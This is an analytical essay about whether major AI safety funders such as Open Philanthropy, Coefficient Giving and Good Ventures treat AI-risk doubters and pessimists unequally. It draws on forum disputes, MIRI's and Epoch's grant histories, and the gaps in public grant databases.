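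A commenter called A.C. Skraeling rewrote this reply as a series of dismissive one-liners. Forum moderators, who had warned Skraeling before, issued a one-month ban for attributing insulting words to Karnofsky. The same comment included the anthropologist David Graeber's idea that people with little power spend a lot of effort imagining what the powerful think, while the powerful can get by without doing the same. This fits grantmaking well, since an applicant may study Coefficient's preferences for weeks, but a grantmaker with hundreds of applicants can't study each one as closely and may not notice how carefully applicants choose their words.

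ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that deep criticism was safe. They had suggested, for example, that institutions in the movement offer known critics a year of funding to write at length. Coefficient has arguably sent such signals about AI by renewing its grants to the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI. Neither group is known for attacking Coefficient, so the renewals are better evidence that researchers can safely doubt AI doom than that they can safely criticize the funder.

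### Criticising the donor

Oliver Habryka has made the most specific claim that public criticism affects grants. Replying to Muehlhauser's 2024 statement, he said his "honest best guess" was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very much influence whether Open Philanthropy managed to get a grant funded, and that criticising Open Philanthropy would matter much less. He said people needed to know this when deciding how open to be about their opinions.

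Habryka knew many of the people involved, but he didn't name a grant that anyone had lost in this way. In his replies, Muehlhauser disputed several of Habryka's other points but didn't address this one. The claim is also about criticising a donor, and a researcher could think AI doom very unlikely without criticising Moskovitz.

Habryka's own history doesn't settle whether dependence on a few funders discourages dissent. He had argued in public that the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was quite bad for the world, and Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of his organisation's work apart from LessWrong. But he and Moskovitz disagreed about a great deal, including which people and ideas a donor should be willing to support, so the money might have stopped even if Habryka had kept his opinions private.

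Habryka and Moskovitz had discussed this earlier in 2024, after Berger announced that Good Ventures would leave several smaller areas. Habryka described how some of Open Philanthropy's staff felt about Moskovitz's decisions. Moskovitz replied that if Habryka had read the staff correctly, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions." He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. But he was relying on Habryka's account, and seems to have meant the people who recommend grants, not grant recipients.

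If a funder's staff felt discouraged from dissenting, that would still matter to applicants. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to look obviously safe for the donor's reputation. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own episode but sent a written response. A commenter on the episode noted that Moskovitz had repeatedly objected to people reducing his reasons to reputation.

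If Habryka is right about the lack of contact, applicants and staff both have to guess what Good Ventures will accept, and both may be too cautious. For example, if applicants held back a fifth of the awkward proposals that Good Ventures would accept, and staff dropped a fifth of the rest, 36% of these proposals would be lost without Good Ventures refusing any of them.

Public criticism can also leave applicants guessing more, because funders may respond by explaining less. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he wouldn't explain particular decisions because more information gave people more to attack: "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." His frustration is understandable, since he had spent hours answering critics who he felt kept misreading him. But one of those critics pointed out that when funders explain less, confusion builds up, and people raise it all at once when someone finally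 engages. The people harmed may be applicants who had never criticised him.

### One funder as a structural risk

Berger acknowledged in the same announcement that relying so heavily on one funder "represents a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks. He apologised to the grantees who were losing money and said that more donors would make the field more stable. He was worried about donors changing their minds, and didn't say that dependence discouraged criticism. But a group with only one funder is exposed to both problems, and new donors would help with both.

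Moskovitz wrote that his "apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources" and not from formal control of Open Philanthropy. He said he would be happy to leave its board and hoped other donors would join. If he is right, changing the board's members would do little to reassure a nervous grantee, because the same people would still be paying.

Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the problem. He said it had refused to fund his attempts to attract more donors, including a programme called Lightspeed Grants, and had discouraged him from working on them. By his account, Open Philanthropy refused a specific project, but that project was a new way to give money away, not a piece of dissent. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replied that Jaan Tallinn already wanted to give through these programmes, so it seemed natural for Tallinn to pay for them. Habryka conceded that Open Philanthropy's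 choice wasn't crazy. Moskovitz said he was sorry if its staff had dissuaded Habryka, and that he himself had become fixated on finding more donors after FTX disappeared.

In late 2024, Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser disputed the estimate. The number of donors has grown since then, and Coefficient's figures for 2025 put the share from donors other than Good Ventures well above 5%.

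Habryka has also become a funder. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he and Chen discussed his plans for a better version of the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine its evaluators' ratings. *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership* describes the resulting project as distributing $35 million a quarter. At that rate, it would give away $140 million a year, about four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

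This is presumably Lightcone Commons, since Habryka's organisation is called Lightcone Infrastructure. If so, Moskovitz was one of its first donors, and he has trusted one of his harshest public critics to help give away his money. That is good evidence that criticising him doesn't always rule out working with him. It is less reassuring for an unknown researcher, who doesn't have Habryka's reputation or Tallinn's support.

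### Pressure to sound worried

The complaint most directly about AI doom came from a forum user called titotal, commenting under Muehlhauser's statement. Muehlhauser had written that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue their case loudly and repeatedly. titotal wanted people who think the risk is overblown to do the same, and described "massive social pressure" within effective altruism to take arguments for doom seriously. titotal thought it was not uncommon for people who privately considered AI doom nonsense to say politely that the danger was hard to predict but worryingly high.

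This was an impression about social pressure, and titotal gave no examples and didn't mention grants. But social pressure is hard to separate from pressure from funders when an applicant's friends, colleagues and grantmakers belong to the same community. Someone used to sounding worried at conferences will probably sound worried in a grant application too.

Matthew Barnett, the former Epoch researcher, had a different experience. He described himself as leaning towards scepticism about AI risk, and said that people hadn't unfairly maligned or censored his views much, and that he hadn't felt massive pressure, at least in a strong sense. He complained instead that they had largely ignored his arguments. His account is credible because he had argued in public while working for an organisation that depended heavily on Coefficient's money. Being ignored can still hurt a researcher who needs a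 grant, because a funder who isn't interested in an argument is unlikely to pay anyone to develop it.

Another forum user, Linch, questioned whether Barnett was a good test. Linch thought Barnett's writing sounded sceptical but his estimates of the risk were fairly close to the median. By contrast, Linch said, titotal and another user, Vasco Grilo, put the risk closer to a person's lifetime chance of dying from a lightning strike than from heart disease. Grilo agreed, and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at one in a million.

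Barnett accepted the point about his numbers but said his other beliefs mattered at least as much. He was willing to accept a noticeable increase in risk for faster AI progress. He was largely comfortable with humans losing control to AI, and he doubted that alignment was central to avoiding a catastrophe. He also thought people gave far too much weight to the idea that an AI might hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act. His experience shows that someone can hold these views in public without being excluded from the discussion, but it is weaker evidence of how people would treat a grantee who thought the whole danger was imaginary.

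Others suggested that titotal and the worried people were both right about the pressure they felt. Doubters may tone down their views within effective altruism, and believers may do the same outside it. People at either end of a debate also often feel that the middle treats them unfairly. One commenter compared this to a minimum wage debate in which most people want $15 an hour, and those who want no minimum and those who want $40 both feel pressure to moderate.

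### Who doesn't tell their story

Nobody seems to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 that asked grantees whether they withhold criticism. Anecdotes are a poor substitute, because people who fear losing a grant won't want to say so publicly, and people who criticised a funder and still got their next grant have little to tell.

The amount of visible criticism doesn't show how many grantees keep quiet out of fear. If 100 grantees each had a serious criticism of their funder, ten might publish it under their own names with no bad consequences, five might complain anonymously, and 85 might say nothing. An outsider would see the same 15 criticisms whether 80 of the silent grantees were afraid or were just busy and preferred to get on with their research.

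Some people do criticize funders openly. Berger's announcement drew well over 100 comments, many of them critical, and one person joked that the movement's largest donor was also the one people most often singled out for complaints. But people with a secure job, savings or another funder risk less by complaining than those whose next salary depends on Coefficient, so open argument among the first group doesn't rule out a good deal of fear in the second.

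Still, there is stronger evidence that people fear losing funding for dissent than that funders punish it. Cremer's reviewers, the anonymous reformers and the forum user who hid a project's name all gave money as a reason for caution, but none of them described a funder refusing a grant because of something the applicant had said. Nor were they complaining about the consequences of doubting AI doom. Titotal was, but didn't mention money. Doubters who keep quiet because of these accounts are responding to fears that came mostly from people who had criticised the movement's leaders and donors.

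## Do pessimists say they are shut out too?

The most alarmed people in the field also say that its largest funder avoids people like them. Oliver Habryka made the broadest version of this claim on LessWrong in 2024, after Good Ventures said it was leaving several areas. He wrote that he couldn't think of anyone who had helped create the field of AI safety and could still get money from Open Philanthropy. He named 13 people he thought it would refuse, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Daniel Kokotajlo. He warned that he was partly speculating and was more likely than usual to have some things wrong.

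### Thirteen names

Open Philanthropy had supported at least nine of the 13 at some point. Bostrom and two others worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which got £1.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Yudkowsky and three others worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) while Open Philanthropy was funding it. Hanson had received his grant for AI scenarios, and Joe Carlsmith wrote his best-known report on AI risk while working for Open Philanthropy.

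Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on the list, directly or indirectly, in 2022, but said he was describing how it had changed since. He also meant that these people couldn't get money for the work they considered most important, which makes his claim hard to check. If Bostrom could get a grant to study AI regulation but not to study whether AI systems can suffer, Habryka might count him as shut out even though the grants database would list him as a grantee.

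Someone may also be missing from the database because they didn't want the money. One commenter pointed out that many early safety researchers now work for AI companies or governments. Habryka himself said that the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. Luke Muehlhauser later confirmed that his organisation had funded the centre before and said it would again.

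The people on the list hold very different views on AI doom. Yudkowsky is nearly certain it will happen if anyone builds superintelligence. Hanson is a well-known doubter. Carlsmith's report put the risk at about 5%, which was within the range of estimates held by Open Philanthropy's own contest judges. A funder that chose people by their p(doom) would have no reason to refuse all three.

Habryka's explanation was that grantees had to be people who wouldn't embarrass the donor. He said they had to show what Open Philanthropy considered good judgment in public, avoid saying strange or controversial things, and not seem likely to become its political opponents. Nobody would tell applicants this, he said, and those who didn't work it out would get less money.

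Another commenter described something closer to a bias against alarm. They said Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers, because it thought the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. The commenter thought this had eased and that some of the gatekeeping might have been useful. They named no cases, so an outsider can't judge whether inexperience was the real reason.

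### Yudkowsky's accusation

Yudkowsky has made a narrower complaint, in a post that asked readers to prove him wrong. He believes that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Open Philanthropy based its funding on the beliefs that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that the chance of ruin was under 10%. He cited Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which had a median around 2050, and Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He recalls staff telling him that these reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should address them if it wanted a grant.

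Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen. Six steps that each seem 60% likely give a combined probability of less than 5%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy, because people can give each step a moderate probability and forget that the later steps may become much more likely if the early ones happen.

Some of the replies were about Oxford, which Yudkowsky had also criticised. The philosopher Toby Ord said that in 2017 his median estimate for AGI was 15 years away. In an exercise that year, eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute gave medians from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. These answers are good evidence that people at Oxford took earlier dates seriously, but they weren't deciding who got Open Philanthropy's grants.

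Someone who replied to Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that openness would convince others that AI was important without convincing them it was dangerous. If so, Open Philanthropy was hearing from people whose timelines were shorter than the ones it published, and applicants had no way of knowing.

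Yudkowsky said that letting people disagree didn't count, and asked for an example of someone with the dissenting view who had controlled substantial funding. Muehlhauser may be one, since his own reasoning had long pointed to probable doom, but that depends on how much money he directed before ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky suspected that people who call the danger "hard to predict" but "worryingly high" were mostly being polite. Muehlhauser thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed over how confident anyone can reasonably be about a technology that nobody understands well yet. He wanted those who share Yudkowsky's view to argue it loudly, because he considered a lack of political will the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk.

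But he also said that most concrete progress, such as export controls on computer chips, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. Habryka replied that this quiet work had probably done more harm than good, though he wasn't confident. A grantmaker who agrees with Muehlhauser could share a pessimist's fears and welcome the pessimist's speeches, but still give most of the money to somebody else.

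### What MIRI received

MIRI is the best-known pessimist organisation, and its funding goes back far enough to show how donors' attitudes changed.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 over three years |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 |
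| Date not given | Open Philanthropy | $150,000 to retrain programmers for AI safety |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors | $1.8 million |
| December 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million in matching money |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |

Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI unusually thoroughly before its first grant. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed MIRI's recent research, and one employee spent about 100 hours trying to understand it. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and compared the work to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not the research was good. Open Philanthropy decided against giving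 $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000.

Open Philanthropy saw MIRI's pessimism as a point in its favour. It noted that MIRI gave catastrophic accidents an unusually high probability, and thought it useful for some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. Its main reservation was about MIRI's research, but it also thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being associated with it.

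The second grant was two and a half times as large per year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget.

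Open Philanthropy let a committee set the size of the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgments. MIRI reported that $1.46 million of the grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and the rest from Open Philanthropy's main funders. The five grants total about $14.8 million, and all apparently date from the years when Yudkowsky thinks people who underestimated the danger were in control. Those people's estimates of the danger may have affected how much MIRI got, but they didn't prevent it from getting money.

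Open Philanthropy's pages about MIRI list no grant after 2020, and by 2024 Habryka thought MIRI could no longer get one. A funder could have lost interest for reasons unrelated to MIRI's p(doom). In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, who works there, said that an ambitious research effort in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though he thought it had been worth trying. MIRI had also kept much of its research private because it feared speeding up AI.

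MIRI later turned towards policy and public campaigning. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. Sabien said that MIRI looks for donors who will pay for unusual experiments without a full justification of each one, and that donors who want a known product should give it less. Grantmakers who have to explain in writing what their money will achieve would find such an organisation awkward to fund.

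MIRI (2025) hoped to raise $6 million that December in its first fundraiser in six years, but raised $3.4 million. It didn't accuse anyone of excluding it. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says the organization had been unsure what to expect because its strategy had changed so much since 2019, and that a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced donations.

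Moskovitz then gave MIRI $10 million, more than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to it. MIRI thanked him by name and didn't mention Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, so it isn't clear whether Coefficient's staff had recommended the donation. But Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, was funding the most alarmed group in the field in 2026, when it was at its most outspoken, even if he had shut it out in 2024.

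### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The 2024 announcement said Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of areas making up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and wouldn't enter new ones by default. It didn't name all the areas. A forum user listed the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral concern). Habryka added projects that build up the rationality community, a group around LessWrong that tries to reason better and includes many early safety researchers.

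None of these areas is defined by p(doom). But many of the field's pessimists belong to the rationality community, so a funder that avoids the community will reject a lot of pessimists without considering their p(doom). It would also reject an optimist who ran a summer programme in rationality.

Habryka called the policy a blacklist of associations, because an organisation active in an excluded area could lose support for its other work too. For example, a safety group might have lost its grant because of a side project about shrimp. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed that the policy worked this way, with occasional exceptions when the excluded work was a small part of what the organisation did.

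Moskovitz's account was a bit different. He had tried to judge projects individually, but he didn't have time to get to know everyone, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to let it decide for him. So he cut the areas where he had little conviction and expected the most pain. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a term, because these projects also used up his attention, energy and political influence. Digital minds research, for example, encouraged people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines from the *Terminator* films.

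Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was a major Democratic donor. Muehlhauser agreed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said Habryka had greatly exaggerated the limit. Good Ventures supported the Horizon fellowship, which places people with both parties in Congress. Open Philanthropy also regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars available and too few good projects to fund.

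Habryka doubted that money was plentiful. He knew of one or two such projects that had found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Another forum user didn't mind a donor refusing to pay for politics it disliked, but wanted Good Ventures to say so clearly, because people were choosing careers assuming it might fund them.

Good Ventures relaxed some of these limits in October 2025. It became willing to consider funding work on digital minds, more right-of-centre AI policy, and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term future, mostly case by case. Alexander Berger didn't think the change was huge, because by then his staff could send more projects to other donors. Still, some of the refusals that Habryka predicted in 2024 would be less likely now.

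### Four explanations for a refusal

A rejected applicant could blame the grantmakers' beliefs about AI risk, their lack of time to read the application properly, their fear for the donor's reputation, or the donor's politics. Each of these would affect different applicants.

| Reason for refusals | Which doubters would lose out | Which pessimists would lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about risk | Those whose project is useful only if the danger is small | Those whose project is useful only if doom is close to certain |
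| Reputation | Those likely to cause controversy | The same, and anyone whose warnings might make the donor look foolish |
| Politics | Those on the political right | Those on the political right |
| Lack of time | Those whose work is unfamiliar or hard to assess | The same |

Beliefs about risk probably affect which projects get money more than which people do. A funder who thinks doom is 95% likely may see a worldwide halt to AI development as the only thing worth funding, while one who puts it at 15% may think better safety research is enough. The second funder could reject a campaign for a halt and still hire the campaigner for other work. Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him fits this explanation. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI's pessimism as a reason to fund it, and it has also paid Nora Belrose and Scott Aaronson, who put the risk at 1–2%.

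Concern for the donor's reputation would explain more of Habryka's list. It fits the reservations about MIRI's manners in 2016 and part of Moskovitz's reasoning about digital minds. It would also affect the two sides differently. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and named Moskovitz as one of its funders. An attack like that gives a donor a reason to avoid loud pessimists, but not a polite professor who thinks the danger is tiny, since funding the professor would, if anything, help answer Sacks.

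Moskovitz gave MIRI the $10 million a few months after Sacks's attack, so fear of bad publicity can't have been decisive in that case. He may have become less cautious, or decided that being called a doomer could do him little further harm. He may also simply have liked what MIRI was doing.

Muehlhauser confirmed that politics limits what Good Ventures will fund, but politics probably explains the fewest cases. It wouldn't explain why MIRI or a shrimp welfare group would lose money. But it could matter a lot to a doubter whose views resemble Sacks's. If a grantmaker refused to fund a conservative think tank to argue that AI doom is a fantasy and that regulation is the real danger, the refusal alone wouldn't show whether the grantmaker objected to the think tank's politics or to its view of the risk.

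A shortage of grantmakers caused some refusals. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a lack of staff had held them back for a year or two, though his colleagues had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. A commenter on Habryka's list counted only two technical safety grantmakers on the organisation's website. If each application took 100 hours, the time one employee spent on MIRI in 2016, two people doing nothing else could assess about 36 a year.

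Unusual applicants suffer most when grantmakers are short of time, because a familiar kind of project from a known university takes less effort to judge. That would hurt both MIRI's theorists and a doubter with a novel argument, but not Aaronson. By 2026 Coefficient had 70 full-time staff for AI safety, so if lack of time was the main problem, unusual proposals should now do better. If they don't, the main problem was probably something else.

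### Complaints from both sides

A funder can draw complaints from both doubters and pessimists and still favor one group over the other. Suppose 100 doubters, 100 pessimists and 100 people with views in between apply, all equally good. If the funder accepts 10 doubters, 20 pessimists and 40 of the others, the doubters and the pessimists are both right to complain, but a doubter has half a pessimist's chance. The complaints might sound the same if the funder accepted 20 doubters and 10 pessimists instead.

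The number of complaints isn't much help either. Many pessimists were in the field before Open Philanthropy was. They know its staff, once had its money, and write on the forums its grantmakers read, so people hear about it when the money stops. Doubters who never applied have no lost grant to write about. The two sides also complain about different things. Habryka was talking about organisations that he thought could no longer get funded, titotal about pressure to sound worried, and Matthew Barnett about people ignoring his arguments.

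No doubters' organisation has had a gift like the $10 million Moskovitz gave MIRI, either. That was about 17 times the $577,000 that Open Philanthropy had spent most directly on challenges to the usual case for worry. But MIRI has existed since 2000 and had a staff and a plan to spend the money on. Perhaps no group of doubters could have asked for as much.

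## What do public grant databases show, and what do they leave out?

Complaints from doubters and pessimists don't show which side is less likely to be funded, so it helps to check who received money. Several of the main funders publish lists of their grants. These lists are good evidence of where the money went, but they contain very little about who else wanted it.

| Record | What it contains | Unsuccessful applications |
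|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's databases | Recipient, purpose, amount and date | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations | Recipient, amount from each group of evaluators, conditions, receiving charity | None |
| LTFF's reports and database | Recipient, amount, project summary; older reports also gave reasons | An overall acceptance rate, in at least one report |
| Manifund's project pages | Proposal, votes, comments, money raised | Proposals that raised nothing stay visible |
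| US tax filings | Payer, recipient, amount, purpose | None |

### What an entry contains

A typical entry is short. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists a focus area (potential risks from advanced AI), a recipient, an amount of $1,960,000 and an award date of June 2022, followed by three sentences on what the grant is for, what Epoch does and which focus area the grant belongs to. Coefficient Giving tells grantees in its *Public Frequently Asked Questions* that by default its website will broadly outline the rationale for a grant, but the only rationale in this entry is that Epoch's work fits the focus area. The entry doesn't show whether staff considered anyone else for the work or what Epoch's researchers thought about AI doom.

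Even counting the entries takes some care, because Coefficient Giving now keeps a separate database for each of its funds, sometimes groups similar grants into one entry, and may include contracts for things like public research. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* takes its figure of 226 grants in 2025 from two of these databases, and notes that its compilers didn't know how much Coefficient had given to AI safety in unpublished grants. Coefficient has since closed its forecasting fund and plans to keep that fund's page online until the end of 2026. Open Philanthropy made its big 2025 grant to FRI under the forecasting programme, so anyone who studies such grants in 2027 may need a saved copy of the page.

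The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table has more detail about who supported an applicant. For 2025, it shows how much each track of evaluators recommended. Evaluators on the main track, who included MIRI's two leaders, recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the three evaluators on a smaller track for projects concerned with freedom recommended $1,561,000. But the table doesn't show how much each evaluator recommended, and one of those three is anonymous. It also lists the purpose of nearly every grant as "general support", which doesn't show whether the money was for research that challenges the case for worry.

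These amounts are recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which warns that some may never become grants. The amounts paid can also be quite different. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million in that round, including most of MIRI's recommendation, was matching money, which recipients get only if other donors give too. The Center for AI Safety had a recommendation of $289,000 but had already received $433,911 as a "speculation grant", an advance that the fund makes before the main evaluation.

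The LTFF, which used to publish its reasons for many grants, announced in 2026 that it was closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The new fund will keep using the database and plans to publish quarterly reports explaining a sample of its choices. This would be an improvement for a doubter, since a written reason at least shows what a grantmaker thought worth mentioning.

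### Grants that are hard to find

Coefficient leaves a small number of grants out of its databases. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives several reasons. Some grantees live under governments that target charity workers, some ask for privacy, and some work on contentious political issues where publicity would help their opponents prepare. The last reason could apply to a group on either side of the argument about AI regulation.

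In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most of the individuals it funded and removed some names from older entries. This protects people, but it hides the cases that would be most useful for judging how funders treat doubters. A researcher's opinions could matter a great deal to a grant that pays their salary, though they may make little difference to a $3 million grant to a university. Without the researcher's name, readers can't look up those opinions.

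The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over a reporting period that ran up to April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who accounted for $1.41 million, asked for no public report (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023). *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* had told applicants that anonymous grants were possible. After hearing that detailed write-ups might deter people, the LTFF also offered to refer such applicants to private donors who published nothing. A doubter who didn't want colleagues to know about money from the AI safety world could easily have kept it quiet, and so could a researcher who worried about AI doom but worked at a company that disliked such money.

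Other grants are public but appear under an unexpected name or category. *Longterm Wiki's AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning* describes a grant to expand a research group led by Jaime Sevilla, now the head of Epoch. The recipient was AI Safety Support, so a search for Epoch won't return it. In Open Philanthropy's old listing, Scott Aaronson's grant appears under the University of Texas at Austin, with a title that gives his subject but not his name. Another grant to the same university, $885,000 for AI safety research, is filed under "Global Catastrophic Risks" instead of AI, so a download of only the AI grants wouldn't include it.

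Grant money can also pass through intermediaries. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, receives money from Coefficient and began making its own grants in 2026. If BlueDot funded a doubter, Coefficient's database would show only the payment to BlueDot.

US tax filings can fill a few of these gaps by showing payments that a funder left out of its own database. Private foundations must list the grants they pay in a public annual return, and public charities must name the American organisations to which they gave more than $5,000 that year. But the returns come late, since a foundation with an extension can file its return for 2025 as late as November 2026.

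A tax return also shows who paid for a grant, but someone else may have chosen it. When a gift comes from a donor-advised fund (an account at an outside charity), the charity reports the gift as its own and doesn't have to tell the public who recommended it. Epoch AI says three donations it received, worth $1.1 million in total, came from such funds, and one of the three donors was Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient also uses these funds for some of its grants, so a search of the Good Ventures Foundation's returns would miss some grants that Coefficient's staff approved.

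### One grant with two dates

Public records can give different dates for the same grant, even a large one. Epoch dates a grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, but the funder's entry on the Good Ventures site gives February 2025, as does Longterm Wiki's copy of that entry. Open Philanthropy's listing also has "2025" in the grant's title. According to the Good Ventures entry, the grant was for two years and followed support from April 2023. The entry doesn't mention any grant in between.

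Neither date is obviously wrong. If a two-year grant for general support began in February 2025, it would be odd for Open Philanthropy to give Epoch another $8.5 million for general support only two months later. April 2024 would make more sense because it is a year after the previous large grant. Open Philanthropy may have agreed to the grant in 2024 and recorded it in 2025, or Epoch may have listed the wrong year.

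The date could change what the grant appears to show about tolerance. In January 2025, Sevilla called slowing down AI a mistake, and Epoch was being criticized over OpenAI's funding of its mathematics test. A February 2025 grant would mean that Open Philanthropy renewed Epoch's support within weeks of both events, while an April 2024 grant would have come nine months before them and couldn't show how Open Philanthropy reacted. Dating the grant to 2025 also raises Coefficient's total for Epoch that year from $8.6 million to $12.7 million.

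Open Philanthropy's records match Epoch's list on the amounts of five grants, including the disputed one. The figures for the other four, an $8.5 million grant from April 2025 and three grants from 2026, come from Epoch and total $34.6 million. Epoch would have little reason to invent a grant from a funder that could contradict it. The $22.7 million grant from October 2026 could also be real even if the database has no entry for it, since Coefficient usually takes a few months to publish grants and sometimes waits for the grantee to announce them first.

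### Applications that leave no record

A list of successful grants doesn't show why other applicants failed. At Coefficient, staff find most grantees themselves, and the entries don't show which grantees staff approached and which applied. Even a complete list of refusals would omit doubters whom nobody approached, because they were never refused a grant.

Under its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration in its main round only to applicants who win a speculation grant. Other applicants may never get a full evaluation. The published table starts after this stage, so a reader can't tell whether researchers who doubt AI doom failed to win a speculation grant, were rejected by the main evaluators or never applied.

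Some applications fail because of constraints on the organisation behind the fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's outgoing head wrote that many of the most exciting grants had also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy advocacy. Some unusual grants also risked harming the charity's reputation. Over time, the head had begun to rule out some grants because of what the charity could handle. An independent doubter who wanted to write about AI policy could have missed out on a grant for this reason, even if no one objected to their opinions.

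Applications also move between funders. The LTFF sent most of its open applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission, and said it might pass promising ones to its successor even if it had rejected them. Suppose the LTFF rejects a doubter's application and its successor then funds it. The public record would show only the grant, but if funders also published rejections, it would show one person with a 50% success rate.

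Manifund comes closest to publishing this missing information. It keeps projects that raise no money on its site under the heading "Unfunded Projects", where anyone can read the proposals. It also publishes its evaluations, finances and meeting notes. A researcher could compare the funded and unfunded proposals to see whether donors treated doubters differently.

The list of unfunded projects still needs checking by hand. *Manifund's Long-Term Future Fund*, a page for one category of projects, lists seven that raised money and 13 that didn't, a success rate of 35%. But one of the 13 has "[FUNDED]" at the start of its title, so its author presumably found the money elsewhere. Another has only the number 1 for its title and description, and looks like a test. Counting the first as funded and removing the second raises the rate to eight out of 19, or 42%. A Manifund project can also fail without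 anyone rejecting it, if no donor reads it.

Even a full list of every funder's refusals wouldn't include the reasons, so Luke Muehlhauser's warning that you can't tell from a refusal why it was made would still apply. Outsiders hear about few refusals, mostly from the people refused or their friends, who don't know the reason either.

### The same database, three verdicts

Suppose a funder's database shows 100 grants, and five of them went to doubters. That looks like a low number. Whether it is evidence of unfair treatment depends on the denominator, meaning everyone who applied, including those whom the funder refused. Here are three possibilities, assuming that the doubters' proposals were as good as everyone else's:

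| Doubters who applied | Approved | Others who applied | Approved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 (10%) | 950 | 95 (10%) | Equal treatment |
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 95 (about 10.6%) | Doubters are at a disadvantage |
| 25 | 5 (20%) | 975 | 95 (about 9.7%) | The funder favours doubters |

The database would be identical in all three cases. Someone who thought the funder was biased could look at the five grants and assume that 100 doubters had applied, while the funder's staff could assume that 25 had. Neither could tell from the list if they were wrong.

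An overall acceptance rate can't distinguish between the three cases, because it is 10% in all of them (100 grants from 1,000 applicants). The LTFF's report is rare in giving such a rate. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected at first glance. With 327 grants paid, the lower rate implies about 870 applications. These rates are useful to anyone deciding whether to apply, but they don't show how many applications came from doubters.

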